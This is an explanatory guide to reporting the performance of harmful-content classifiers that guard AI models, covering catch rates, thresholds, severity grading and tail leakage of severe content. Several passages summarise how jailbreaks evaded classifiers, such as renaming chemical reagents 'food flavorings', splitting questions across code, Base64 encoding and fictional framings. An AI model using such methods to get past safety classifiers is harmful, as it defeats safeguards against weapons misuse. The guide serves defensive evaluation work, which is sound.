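# How to report the performance of harmful-content classifiers, including the severe content they miss

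## What a harmful-content classifier does and what its error rates mean

A harmful-content classifier is a program that estimates whether text passing between a user and an AI model breaks a safety policy, for example by requesting or giving instructions for making a chemical weapon. Companies that offer large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) use classifiers because a model trained to refuse harmful requests will sometimes answer them anyway. The classifier is rarely the only safeguard. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), for example, describes combining system-level classifiers with the model's own refusals and offline detection of abuse.

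When a classifier flags content, the service can block the exchange or send it elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, flagged requests to Claude Fable 5 go to Opus 5, which has less biological capability and is therefore less useful to a malicious user. The help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that the checks on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 cover everything the model reads, including files, memory and web search results, so text the user never typed can trigger the switch.

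Evaluators usually summarize a classifier's performance by its average catch rate, the share of harmful test items it flags. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, points out that evaluators do this for every common type of classifier and that the average gives every catch the same weight. Equal weighting works poorly when a few items are far more dangerous than the rest, because a classifier can miss most of the dangerous ones and still have an excellent average.

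### Where the classifier sits

An input classifier scores the user's request. It can stop an exchange before the model generates any text, but it can't take the model's answer into account. An output classifier scores only the answer. An exchange classifier scores the request and answer together.

The reason to score the whole exchange is that some attacks split the harm between the request and the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes users who got a model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings". An output classifier passes the resulting answer because it looks innocent on its own, but it looks harmful beside the request that set up the substitution. Other attackers split a harmful question across a block of computer code and had the model reassemble it, which got the question past the input classifier.

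The exchange classifier that Cunningham and colleagues built at Anthropic first scores the request alone, then rescores the conversation as the model generates its answer, one batch of tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. Human testers found fewer than half as many serious vulnerabilities per query as they had found in the older system, which used two separate classifiers. The new classifier cost about 50% more to run. The two systems guarded different Claude models, but Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this difference affected the comparison much.

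The classifier's position also determines what counts as an "item" when someone computes an error rate. Catching 95% of harmful requests is different from catching 95% of harmful exchanges, because the model would have refused some of those requests anyway. A leak ordinarily means a harmful item that reaches the user. Karne, who tested classifiers on requests, counts a leak when the classifier misses a harmful request and the model answers it. This differs slightly from the ordinary meaning, because the answer to a harmful request can be harmless.

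### What kind of program it is

Most deployed classifiers are language models fine-tuned (trained further) on examples labelled safe or unsafe. Well-known ones include Llama Guard, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard. Developers can generate the examples instead of collecting them from real users. Anthropic generated its examples from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules that, for instance, allow help with college chemistry homework but not with synthesizing Schedule 1 chemicals. The drawback of fine-tuning is that developers must retrain the classifier to change its policy, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* notes.

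The model introduced in that announcement, gpt-oss-safeguard, instead takes the written policy as part of its input, reasons about whether the content breaks it, and returns a label. A developer can therefore edit the policy and run the model again. However, OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on the model states that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still do better, and that reasoning over every piece of content takes a lot of time and computing power. For its own in-house version, OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to select which content the reasoning model should assess.

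Probes take much less computation than either. While a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called activations. A probe is a small model that takes these activations as input. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest version, which multiplies each token's activations by a set of learned weights and averages the results over the whole text. Since the guarded model has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate small language model doing the same job needs roughly 8 billion.

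### From a score to a decision

A probe or a fine-tuned classifier produces a score, often squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. The operator picks a threshold, and the system flags every item that scores at or above it. In symbols, with s(x) for the score of item x and τ for the threshold:

flag x if s(x) ≥ τ

Lowering τ flags more harmful items but also more harmless ones, so a catch rate means little without the share of harmless traffic flagged at the same threshold. Researchers commonly choose τ by fixing that share. Karne set each classifier to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, while Cunningham and colleagues calibrated several of theirs to 0.1% on WildChat. Some classifiers return only a verdict, with no score to apply a threshold to, as when Kramár and colleagues asked a Gemini model directly whether a prompt was an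 attack.

Large services often chain classifiers into a cascade. Kramár and colleagues tested a version with two thresholds. An item passes if the probe's score is below the lower threshold, and the system flags it if the score reaches the upper one. Anything in between goes to a slower, more capable language model. In Cunningham and colleagues' system, the probe sends every suspicious exchange to a second classifier, and the final decision is based on a weighted sum of the two scores (0.55 for the probe, 0.45 for the classifier). During a month's trial on live traffic, the probe sent on about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges were flagged. The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because each one uses only a little extra computing and no user notices. A first-stage miss is more serious because the exchange never reaches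 the second classifier, which might have caught it.

### The four outcomes

Suppose a grader, meaning the person or model whose judgement stands as the true label, has marked each item harmful or harmless. Every item then falls into one of four groups:

- true positives (TP), harmful items that the classifier flags
- false negatives (FN), harmful items that it misses
- false positives (FP), harmless items that it flags
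- true negatives (TN), harmless items that it passes

The basic rates are all ratios of these counts:

- catch rate = TP / (TP + FN)
- miss rate = FN / (TP + FN) = 1 − catch rate
- false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)
- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- base rate = (TP + FN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN)

Papers use different names for these rates, so readers should check each rate's denominator before comparing figures. Most machine-learning papers call the catch rate "recall". *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of programs that watch for misbehaviour by AI models, pairs the miss rate with a "false alarm rate". *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for classifiers that guard reasoning models, calls the same two quantities the false-negative and false-positive rates.

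False positives also harm users. In June 2026, a writer for Understanding AI asked Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the system switched him to a weaker model because of the question, though it later got a normal answer. Errors like this can make a service nearly useless for people who work in biology or network security, so operators work hard to keep the false-positive rate low.

The false-positive rate is easy to confuse with the flag rate, the share of all traffic that the classifier flags. Cunningham and colleagues define their 0.05% as the proportion of production queries refused, including harmful ones, but Anthropic's public summary describes the same figure as refusals "on harmless queries". When harmful traffic is rare, the false-positive rate can't be much above the 0.05% flag rate, but it could be well below it.

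The base rate needs a unit. On a social network one post may reach nobody or a million people, so Meta counts views: if 20 of every 10,000 views on Facebook land on violating content, the prevalence is 0.20%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) writes the same idea as a formula, with C for the number of times that users saw an item and Y equal to 1 if the item violates the policy and 0 if not:

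prevalence = (sum of C × Y over all items) / (sum of C over all items)

In a private chat the reader is normally the person who asked, and counting exchanges will do.

### A worked example

A hypothetical service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 10,000 are harmful, a base rate of 0.1%. The operator has sorted the harmful exchanges into severity tiers by how much harm each could do if it reached the user. For simplicity, the classifier is the only safeguard in this example, so any harmful content it misses reaches the user.

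| Severity tier | Harmful exchanges a day | Catch rate | Flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9,000 | 98% | 8,820 | 180 |
| Medium | 950 | 90% | 855 | 95 |
| Severe | 50 | 60% | 30 | 20 |
| All | 10,000 | 97.05% | 9,705 | 295 |

The classifier catches 97.05% of harmful exchanges on average, but it misses 20 of the 50 severe ones each day. The average hides this because it weights each tier by its size, and the severe tier makes up only half a percent of the harmful traffic. If the classifier caught none of the severe items, the average would drop to 96.75%. If it caught all of them, the average would rise to 97.25%. Performance on the severe tier can therefore change the average by at most half a percentage point, a difference too small for many evaluators to report.

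Precision depends on the harmless side too. Write b for the base rate, r for the catch rate and f for the false-positive rate. Then:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose the classifier flags 0.1% of harmless exchanges. There are 9,990,000 of those a day, so it raises 9,990 false alarms against 9,705 correct flags, and precision is 49%. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the level in Karne's tests, there would be 99,900 false alarms and precision would fall to about 9%. On a test set that is half harmful and half harmless, the same classifier, still at 1%, would have a precision of 99%. Only the base rate has changed, and people who forget this (the base-rate fallacy) will expect flags on the live service to be more reliable than they are.

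Scores calculated from precision have the same problem. One popular score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and catch rate. A monitor that flags everything earns an F1 of 0.667 on a set where half the examples are harmful, but would earn about 0.002 on the invented service. *TRACE* treats a high F1 as a reliable sign that a classifier blocks unsafe content and lets safe content pass, but results from *PreAct-Bench* (2026) show why it may not be. In this benchmark, a monitor has to predict from an AI agent's early steps whether the agent will end up doing something unethical, and each unethical sequence is paired with an ethical one. A very small general-purpose model, Qwen3-0.6B-Instruct, scored 0.667 in all five subject areas, the same as flagging everything would, while the purpose-built Qwen3Guard-8B averaged 0.222.

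### Tail leakage

The 20 severe exchanges that get through are the service's tail leakage. The term has no settled definition. A workable one covers the items in the highest severity tier that get through, and it comes in two forms. As a rate:

tail leakage rate = missed severe items / all severe items = 20 / 50 = 40%

As a count over some period:

tail leakage count = volume × base rate of severe items × miss rate on severe items

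For one day that gives 10,000,000 × 0.000005 × 0.40 = 20, or 7,300 a year. (Other measures of the tail weight items by severity or concentrate on the worst cases; these two are the simplest.)

The miss rate and the number of exchanges used in the count both have to come from the severe tier. Multiplying the average miss rate of 2.95% by the 50 severe exchanges would predict one or two misses a day, which is too low by a factor of more than thirteen. Meta's *False Positive Volume* sets out the same rule for the opposite error, the removal of innocent posts. Meta acts on hundreds of millions of posts a quarter for spam and fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement, so it measures precision separately for each kind of violation, multiplies by that kind's volume, and then adds the results.

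The tail leakage rate is the figure to use when choosing between two classifiers, provided both are tested on the same severe items. The rate depends on the items as well as the classifier. Karne wrote 647 harmful requests in several wordings with the same intent, and at one fixed threshold Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the blunt versions and 15% of the indirect ones. A 40% tail leakage rate could rise or fall sharply by next month if people asking for severe content learn to phrase their requests differently.

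The count of missed severe items shows how much dangerous material is getting out, and it can rise while the miss rate falls, or fall while the rate rises. Suppose the operator halves the miss rate on severe items from 40% to 20%, but word spreads and severe requests triple from 50 to 150 a day. Thirty now get through each day, up from 20, although the classifier is plainly better. If severe requests instead fall to 20 a day while the miss rate climbs to 75%, the count drops to 15 although the classifier is much worse. The count also doubles when traffic doubles, even if nothing else changes. A small service with the same classifier and the same mix of requests, but a hundredth of the traffic, would have the same 40% miss rate and let through about one severe exchange every five days. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the exchanges contain, which neither the count nor the rate measures.

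## Building the test set and grading severity

In the worked example, the operator already knew which 50 of the day's exchanges were severe. In practice, someone has to collect test items, decide which are harmful and grade how much harm each could do. Those decisions can change the severe catch rate by several percentage points even if the classifier stays the same.

### Traffic samples, hard cases and attacks

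A random sample of traffic supports claims about the service in ordinary use, such as "the classifier catches 97% of our users' harmful exchanges". But it contains few harmful exchanges and almost no severe ones, so operators add hard cases and attack attempts. Hard cases are items that earlier systems handled badly or that sit near the edge of the policy. They show whether a new version fixes known weaknesses. Attack attempts are items that a person or program wrote to get past the safeguards, and they support claims about those particular attacks.

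OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on hard cases that OpenAI built around conversations its existing models hadn't handled ideally. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. It also tested the model without the safeguards that surround it in ChatGPT, which is another reason the figures don't describe what users experience.

Choosing items that earlier models failed also skews comparisons between models. Attacker models wrote the card's fixed set of jailbreak prompts to get past earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected those earlier models to do worse on them. Part of Astra's lead may therefore come from the choice of prompts. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in training, which helps show whether Astra's robustness extends beyond its training attacks but doesn't remove the bias against older models.

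A model can score very differently on different kinds of prompts. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the model responded safely to 96.9% of a filtered set of risky prompts resembling production traffic, but to 87.9% of prompts from testers with biosafety-relevant PhDs who were trying to break it. Pooling the two sets at nine filtered prompts per tester prompt would give 96.0%, and the reverse ratio would give 88.8%. Neither pooled figure describes real use, because no group of users sends either mixture. An evaluator can combine results from different sets only by weighting each set by its real share of traffic, and nobody knows that share for a hand-picked set of hard cases.

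The same problem arises when someone combines the catch rates of a cascade's stages. OpenAI tested the agent's first-stage classifier, which detects biology content, on a production-like mix and measured a catch rate of 96.0%. It tested the second stage, a reasoning model that looks for dangerous biology, on hard cases and measured 83.8%. Multiplying the two gives 80.4%, which isn't the cascade's catch rate on any real set of exchanges.

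### Scales for grading severity

OpenAI's agent card sorts biological content by the kind of help it gives:

- Biological weaponization is help with real bioweapons work that is unlikely to have any legitimate use, such as evading the screening of DNA orders.
- High-risk dual-use biology is help that meaningfully advances the design, modification, growth or deployment of a self-replicating biological agent, even if the user wants to make a vaccine.
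- Low-risk dual-use biology is general explanation that wouldn't directly equip anyone to do the laboratory work.

These categories are practical because each leads to a different action. OpenAI trained the model to refuse all weaponization requests and to withhold detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics, and it planned to give vetted customers the dual-use detail. But the line between the top two categories depends on whether the help has a legitimate use, not on how many people it could hurt. Detailed help with growing a dangerous virus might do as much damage as help with evading DNA screening. If an operator counted only weaponization as severe, its tail leakage figure would exclude the help with growing the virus.

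*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a test of how models handle biology questions, uses a similar division. Its 542 prompts comprise 249 on catastrophic risks, 149 on dual-use research and 144 harmless ones, some of them deliberately close to the boundary. *BioTIER* grades the request, whereas OpenAI's second-stage monitor applies its taxonomy to the model's response. A request and its response can fall into different tiers, so a report has to state which one it grades.

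Severity tiers are useful only if a report gives results for each one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the language model Beam refused 62.9% of the catastrophic prompts and 67.3% of the dual-use ones. A pooled figure of about 64.5% would have hidden that Beam was no more likely to refuse the more dangerous requests.

Another approach is to grade the expected harm of each answer. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, had a reasoning model place responses on a four-level scale that combines how bad the harm could be with how likely it is. They summarize the levels roughly as follows:

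| Level | Worst-case severity and likelihood |
|---|---|
| Negligible | Low severity, or extremely low likelihood |
| Low | Moderate severity, low likelihood |
| Moderate | Moderate severity, non-trivial likelihood |
| High | High severity, or a high likelihood of moderate or severe harm |

Of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers to biology prompts, 14.7% were of moderate or high severity, compared with 42.7% for the older model o3. Counting unsafe answers alone would have missed that improvement. But the scale is hard to use for measuring the most severe answers because its summary, read literally, puts an answer that could kill thousands, but almost certainly won't, in both the top and bottom levels. Graders can avoid this by recording worst-case severity and likelihood separately, then combining them by a written rule.

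*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, uses a 100-point scale to grade answers that comply with hazardous requests. A judge gives each answer 0 to 25 points for each of four qualities: how complete it is, how easily someone could carry it out, how accessible the resources are, and how far it goes beyond public sources. The rubric sets 10 points for textbook-level content and 25 for operational content.

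The components make it easier to see why two graders disagree. They can also expose differences that the total hides. An answer scoring 25, 25, 25 and 0 is a complete, workable and accessible recipe that anyone could already find, while an answer with about 19 on everything has nearly the same total. None of the components measures the scale of the consequences, though. Full instructions for a mild poison could outscore partial instructions for a pandemic virus, so an operator using this rubric to define a severe tier would need to grade consequences as well. (Turning such grades into severity-weighted scores is a separate problem, which a later section takes up.)

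Severity labels should also not depend on how a prompt is disguised. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) built a benchmark, BELLS, that classifies prompts both by harm (benign, borderline or harmful) and by whether they are direct requests or jailbreaks. They wrote or collected 990 direct prompts and turned them into more than 5,000 adversarial ones, using encodings such as Base64, fictional framings, and an attacking model that rewrites a prompt until it works.

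This design showed that some commercial filters were detecting the jailbreak template rather than the harmful content. LLM Guard, a filter made by ProtectAI, did well against some sophisticated jailbreaks but flagged none of the direct prompts about hacking or about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. According to the accompanying post, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, most of the specialized filters flagged anything inside a jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe. These filters would have looked good on a test set containing only harmful jailbreaks, because the problem shows up only when harmless requests are put in the same templates.

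The severity axis in BELLS is too coarse to define a severe tier, because "harmful" covers both harassment and CBRN weapons. Results by subject partly make up for this. Lakera Guard caught 90% of the direct hacking prompts and 63% of the CBRN ones. But with about 30 prompts per subject, a single prompt changes a subject's detection rate by about three percentage points.

In *Measuring What Matters*, a safety-testing guide from Singapore's government technology agency, Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) advise adding a severity level only when it would lead to a different response. In their scheme, discriminatory language might get a user a warning, while hate speech could lead to an immediate ban.

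### Checking the graders

An operator can check its severity grades by having at least two experts grade each severe item without seeing each other's labels or the classifier's score. Jin and colleagues did something similar when they gave three experts in chemical and biological safety 50 conversations and 50 individual answers, with the models' names and the automatic judge's scores removed.

Raw agreement is a poor summary when one tier is tiny. Suppose two graders each mark 50 of the invented service's 10,000 harmful exchanges as severe, but only 30 exchanges appear on both lists. The graders disagree on 40 exchanges, so they agree on 99.6%. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. With p for observed agreement and e for agreement expected by chance:

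kappa = (p − e) / (1 − e) = (0.996 − 0.99005) / (1 − 0.99005) ≈ 0.60

Agreement within the severe tier is easier to interpret. When one grader calls an exchange severe, the other agrees 60% of the time. An operator should report this rate for every tier, because near-perfect agreement on mild items can hide substantial disagreement about severe ones.

The experts in the FUSE study reached a kappa of 0.71 on conversations and 0.68 on answers when sorting items into three verdicts. One expert was consistently stricter and never gave an answer more than 20, 20, 15 and 20 on the four components, so their totals could not exceed 75. If an operator defined "severe" as a total above 75, this expert would never grade an answer as severe, even while ranking the answers much as the others did.

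Automatic graders need the same check. Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as their main judge. Its ranking of the conversations correlated well with the experts' average (0.78), but it scored them 23.8 points too safe on a 100-point scale. The error was much larger for conversations the experts called unsafe (a median gap of 46 points) than for those they called safe (3.5 points). On individual answers, the judge overstated the harm instead, most for the safe answers and hardly at all for the unsafe ones. Fifty items of each type is a small sample, but the pattern suggests that subtracting one average error from every score wouldn't work. A later section explains how to correct estimates for grader error.

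A judge can also score models from its own family differently. GPT-4o-mini scored answers from GPT models 7.9 points more harmful than five alternative judges did on average, compared with a gap of 1.4 to 2.6 points for other model families. Mariaccia and colleagues faced a related risk because they used GPT-4 to propose labels and also tested it as a classifier. They used a separate evaluation set for GPT-4 and had two AI safety experts review the labels.

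Reviewers will still disagree about some items after discussion, especially dual-use ones. Both benchmarks mostly kept these items out of their headline results. Marshall and colleagues included a prompt only if the reviewing experts reached consensus. Mariaccia and colleagues required unanimity on borderline and harmful items, and left borderline items out of their overall score because they aren't clearly harmful.

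Excluding disputed items produces cleaner labels but probably an easier test. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, SecureBio's summary of its own benchmark, reports that the harmless questions cautious models wrongly refused were usually right at the boundary of risk. It is better to keep disputed items in a separate group, publish how many there are, and calculate the severe catch rate with and without them.

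Graders may also disagree because they have different users in mind. BioTIER's dual-use prompts are those a model should refuse for the general public but answer for verified researchers. Two experts could agree on how dangerous such a prompt is and still label it differently. Asking graders separately how much harm an answer could do and who should be allowed to have it removes that source of confusion.

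### How five labels change the severe catch rate

The invented service's classifier catches 30 of its 50 severe items, or 60%. Suppose a second review moves five of those items down to the medium tier. The new severe catch rate depends on whether the classifier had caught them:

| The five relabelled items | Severe items left | Caught | Missed | Severe catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All caught | 45 | 25 | 20 | 55.6% |
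| Three caught, two missed | 45 | 27 | 18 | 60.0% |
| All missed | 45 | 30 | 15 | 66.7% |

The range is 11 points, though the classifier made the same decisions throughout. The average catch rate is 97.05% in every row because all five items are still harmful, so readers who see only the average won't notice the change.

The problem in the last row can easily arise after a disappointing test, when a team rechecks whether the missed items were really severe. Some won't have been, and relabelling those is correct. But the team would find similar mistakes among the caught items, so checking only the misses inflates the catch rate. Settling the labels before running the classifier prevents this. If a later review is unavoidable, the reviewers should regrade caught and missed items together without knowing which are which.

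Severe items misgraded as medium can also distort the severe catch rate. The medium tier contains 95 missed items, and if five of them were really severe, the rate would be 30 out of 55, or 54.5%.

### Contaminated and duplicated items

A classifier may do well on a test because its developers trained it on the same items, a problem known as contamination. *GuardNet* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a detector called protectai-v2 had a perfect F1 score on a test set that overlapped with public data, and an F1 of zero on 200 prompts it hadn't seen. The paper treats this as evidence of memorization, which may be right, but the two sets might also test different skills. The unseen set consists largely of plainly worded requests, the kind that ProtectAI's LLM Guard missed in the BELLS tests.

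*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), which tested ten guard models, reports a 57.2% drop in performance on new prompts and suggests contamination as a possible cause. Performance can also drop because new prompts are harder. The most convincing check for contamination uses new prompts that match the old ones in subject, severity and style of wording, so that novelty is the main difference.

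Near-duplicates make the evidence look stronger than it is. Jin and colleagues compared their 200 harm queries by breaking each into overlapping eight-character strings, then dividing the number of strings two queries shared by the number of distinct strings in the two combined. At a cutoff of 0.80, 38 queries were redundant, leaving 162 effective ones. Treating all 200 as independent would make the margin of error too small by a factor of √(200/162), or 1.11.

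Comparing characters won't catch paraphrases, so test builders should also record which original request each item came from. Goh and colleagues applied attack templates to 1,600 basic prompts and obtained 33,600 more. The larger set is informative about the templates, but it still covers only 1,600 underlying requests. All versions of a request should go on the same side of the split between training and test data, or the classifier will be tested on variants of requests it was trained on.

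Keeping a test set private reduces contamination and keeps dangerous prompts out of circulation, but it also means fewer outsiders can check the labels. BELLS, its successor *BELLS-O* (2026) and BioTIER restrict access to their data.

### Why severe items are scarce

On the invented service, one in 200,000 exchanges is severe. A random sample of 10,000 exchanges would have about a 5% chance of containing even one severe exchange, and an operator would need to grade roughly 10 million to find 50.

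An easier method is to collect severe items from what the classifier has already flagged, but the classifier would then catch all of them. Collecting items it missed in the past instead lowers the measured catch rate. OpenAI's test of the agent's reasoning monitor included jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, so the 83.8% catch rate probably understates how well the monitor would do on ordinary dangerous biology.

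Most developers therefore write severe items or generate them with a model. BELLS-O combines hand-written prompts, selected outside samples and synthetic prompts that passed quality checks. Synthetic items are easy to produce, but their style can distort the result. If a generator produces mostly blunt wording, for instance, the test would overstate the performance of a classifier like Llama Guard 3, which missed most of Karne's indirect requests. Marshall and colleagues had 15 experts write the BioTIER prompts by hand and vary their directness, length, tone and framing. They also obscured the biological agent in some prompts so that a model couldn't rely on keywords.

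Another way to deal with scarcity is to borrow items from existing benchmarks, but this can fill a test set meant to be severe with milder material. FUSE took its 200 harm queries from public tests of laboratory safety, laboratory protocols and hazardous knowledge. Jin and colleagues count 71 queries on chemical safety, 64 on general enabling biology and only three on chemical warfare agents. A high catch rate on such a set would be almost no evidence of how well a classifier handles requests for chemical weapons.

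## Setting the threshold and reporting the average catch rate

An operator has to fix the threshold before measuring a catch rate, and usually does so using only harmless traffic. The operator chooses what share of harmless items the classifier may flag, called the false-positive budget, and finds the threshold that flags that share. The operator then measures the catch rate at that threshold on harmful items that were not used to set it.

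### Setting the threshold on harmless traffic

A sample of ordinary traffic contains some harmful items, which the operator has to remove before setting the threshold. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), researchers judged 2.7% of randomly chosen posts from the social network Bluesky to be unsafe. If an operator treated these unsafe posts as harmless and set the threshold to flag 1% of the sample, correct flags could make up the entire 1%. The threshold would then be too high, and the classifier would miss harmful posts it could have caught.

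The same mistake matters on the invented service, where only 0.1% of exchanges are harmful. At its current threshold, the classifier flags 19,695 exchanges a day, of which 9,990 are harmless and 9,705 are harmful. A threshold set to flag 0.1% of raw traffic would flag only 10,000 a day, about half as many.

Graders don't have to grade the whole sample, because only the highest scores affect the threshold. With 100,000 exchanges and a 0.1% budget, they can work down from the top score until they have found 100 harmless exchanges. The score of the hundredth harmless exchange becomes the threshold.

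A smaller sample makes the threshold less reliable. With 10,000 harmless exchanges, a 0.1% budget depends on ten of them, and the true false-positive rate could be from about 0.05% to 0.17% (a 95% interval). On the invented service, that would mean roughly 5,000 to 17,000 false alarms a day. With 100,000 exchanges, the range narrows to 0.08% to 0.12%.

The size of the budget depends partly on how far the operator needs to trust a flag. At 0.1%, the invented service's precision is 49%. With b for the base rate, r for the catch rate and P for the desired precision, the budget f has to be:

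f = (b × r × (1 − P)) / ((1 − b) × P)

For 90% precision, f comes to about 0.011%, roughly a tenth of the current budget. This assumes the catch rate stays at 97.05%, but the stricter threshold would probably lower it.

Another approach is to compare the costs of the two errors. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, uses a formula that, with m for the miss rate and λ for the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm, reads:

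average cost = (1 − b) × f + b × λ × m

Suppose raising the invented service's budget from 0.1% to 1% would lift the catch rate to 98.5%. The classifier would catch 145 more harmful exchanges a day but raise 89,910 more false alarms. The change would be worthwhile only if a miss were at least 620 times as bad as a false alarm. That might be true of a severe miss but not a mild one, and a single λ gives both the same weight.

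Some classifiers score each kind of harm separately, and every score needs a threshold. Bluesky's automatic moderator applies fixed thresholds to scores from Hive, a commercial classifier. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) identifies harmful posts that scored just below a threshold, and others that received scores near the maximum in categories where the moderator had no rule. The categories also have to share one limit on how much harmless traffic is flagged. If ten categories each flag a different 0.1% of harmless traffic, together they flag 1%.

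### Measuring the catch rate on separate items

Tuning the threshold on the test items usually makes the reported result look better than it should. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) tuned thresholds for Jev, a model that returns a probability of harm, on the same 970 prompts they used to evaluate it. They describe the thresholds as exploratory. A scheme that also checked the chatbot's answer when a request had a middling score did slightly better than a single threshold on those prompts, but the advantage didn't appear consistently on held-out prompts.

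Their results for individual prompt sets also show how much the choice of harmful items matters. AdvBench consists of harmful requests, while XSTest has both unsafe prompts and safe ones that sound dangerous, such as a question about choking an opponent in judo. The counts below are of prompts that Jev flagged before the chatbot could refuse them.

| Threshold | AdvBench flagged | XSTest unsafe flagged | XSTest safe flagged |
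|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 517 of 520 (99.4%) | 181 of 200 (90.5%) | 24 of 250 (9.6%) |
| 0.90 | 510 of 520 (98.1%) | 151 of 200 (75.5%) | 1 of 250 (0.4%) |

Raising the threshold lowers the catch rate by about one percentage point on AdvBench and 15 on XSTest. An operator who tested only on AdvBench would conclude that the change had almost no effect on the catch rate. XSTest's safe prompts are unusually hard, so Jev would probably have a lower false-positive rate on ordinary traffic at the same threshold.

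A useful report of the average catch rate describes both the harmless and the harmful sample. It might state that a threshold set to flag 0.1% of 100,000 harmless exchanges from the service's own traffic caught 97.05% of 10,000 separate harmful ones. The operator should also measure the false-positive rate again on fresh harmless traffic, because the first sample may have been unusual and the rate shifts as traffic changes.

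### What the other common measures leave out

Accuracy is the share of all items that the classifier labels correctly. On the invented service, the classifier makes 10,285 errors a day (295 misses and 9,990 false alarms), so its accuracy is 99.897%. A classifier that flagged nothing would make 10,000 errors and have an accuracy of 99.900%.

A test set that is half harmful removes this problem, but accuracy still doesn't show whether a classifier mostly flags harmless items or misses harmful ones. Hu tested a range of models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven public safety benchmarks. GPT-4.1-mini classified 84.7% of items correctly and Gemma-2-9B 82.7%. But GPT-4.1-mini flagged 5.7% of harmless items and missed 24.9% of harmful ones, while Gemma flagged 27.2% and missed 7.5%. Their macro-F1 scores, which average the F1 for harmful and harmless items, were also only two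 points apart.

The ordinary F1 score does not count true negatives, which make up nearly all the traffic on a live service. The threshold that gives the highest F1 also depends on how F1 is calculated. When Cognetti and Krishnamachari scored Jev alone, the F1 for harmful prompts peaked at a threshold of 0.60. When they calculated macro-F1 from the whole system's decisions, it peaked at 0.74.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, can be computed without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the catch rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. This makes AUROC a good measure of how well a classifier ranks items overall, but most of the area comes from false-positive rates that no operator would accept.

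A classifier that catches nothing until its false-positive rate reaches 1%, and everything after that, has an AUROC of 0.99 but catches nothing at a false-positive budget of 0.1%. Suppose another classifier catches 90% of harmful items with no false positives, and its catch rate then rises linearly to 100% as its false-positive rate rises to 100%. Its AUROC is only 0.95, but it catches at least 90% of harmful items at the 0.1% budget. AUROC is also insensitive to a small severe tier. Severe items make up half a percent of the invented service's harmful items, so even if they all scored below every harmless item, they could lower AUROC by at most 0.005.

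The catch rate at a fixed false-positive rate describes the classifier as the operator will use it. But like the other measures, it gives every catch equal weight.

### Comparisons of public guard models

In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, the largest of the recent comparisons described here, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) tested 14 open models on 79,331 prompts, 43,393 of them labelled unsafe. They ranked the models by catch rate because they consider a miss worse than a false alarm. They didn't hold the false-positive rate fixed, but it can be calculated from the catch rates and precisions they report. The table gives this rate for some of the models and for a hypothetical classifier that flags everything.

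| Classifier | Catch rate | False-positive rate (calculated) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard, "controversial" counted as unsafe | 84.0% | 46% | 0.756 |
| Nemotron Safety | 77.3% | 31% | 0.761 |
| Granite Guardian | 68.8% | 25% | 0.726 |
| Qwen Guard, "controversial" counted as safe | 46.8% | 7% | 0.613 |
| ShieldGemma | 45.5% | 12% | 0.586 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 24.9% | 7% | 0.380 |
| Flagging everything | 100% | 100% | 0.707 |

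A classifier that flagged everything would rank first by catch rate and have a higher F1 than eight of the 14 models. Qwen Guard, which ranked first, flagged nearly half the safe prompts. These prompts are probably harder to classify than ordinary traffic, but the invented service would block millions of harmless exchanges a day at anything close to that rate.

Qwen Guard's rank depends on whether its third label, "controversial", counts as safe or unsafe. The model ranked first because Harsh and colleagues counted controversial prompts as unsafe, and it would have ranked tenth otherwise. The three labels are in effect a coarse score with two possible thresholds. Counting controversial prompts as safe allows a fairer comparison with gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, because both models then flag about 7% of safe prompts. Qwen Guard still catches almost twice as many unsafe prompts, so its lead over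 that model isn't just a result of flagging more.

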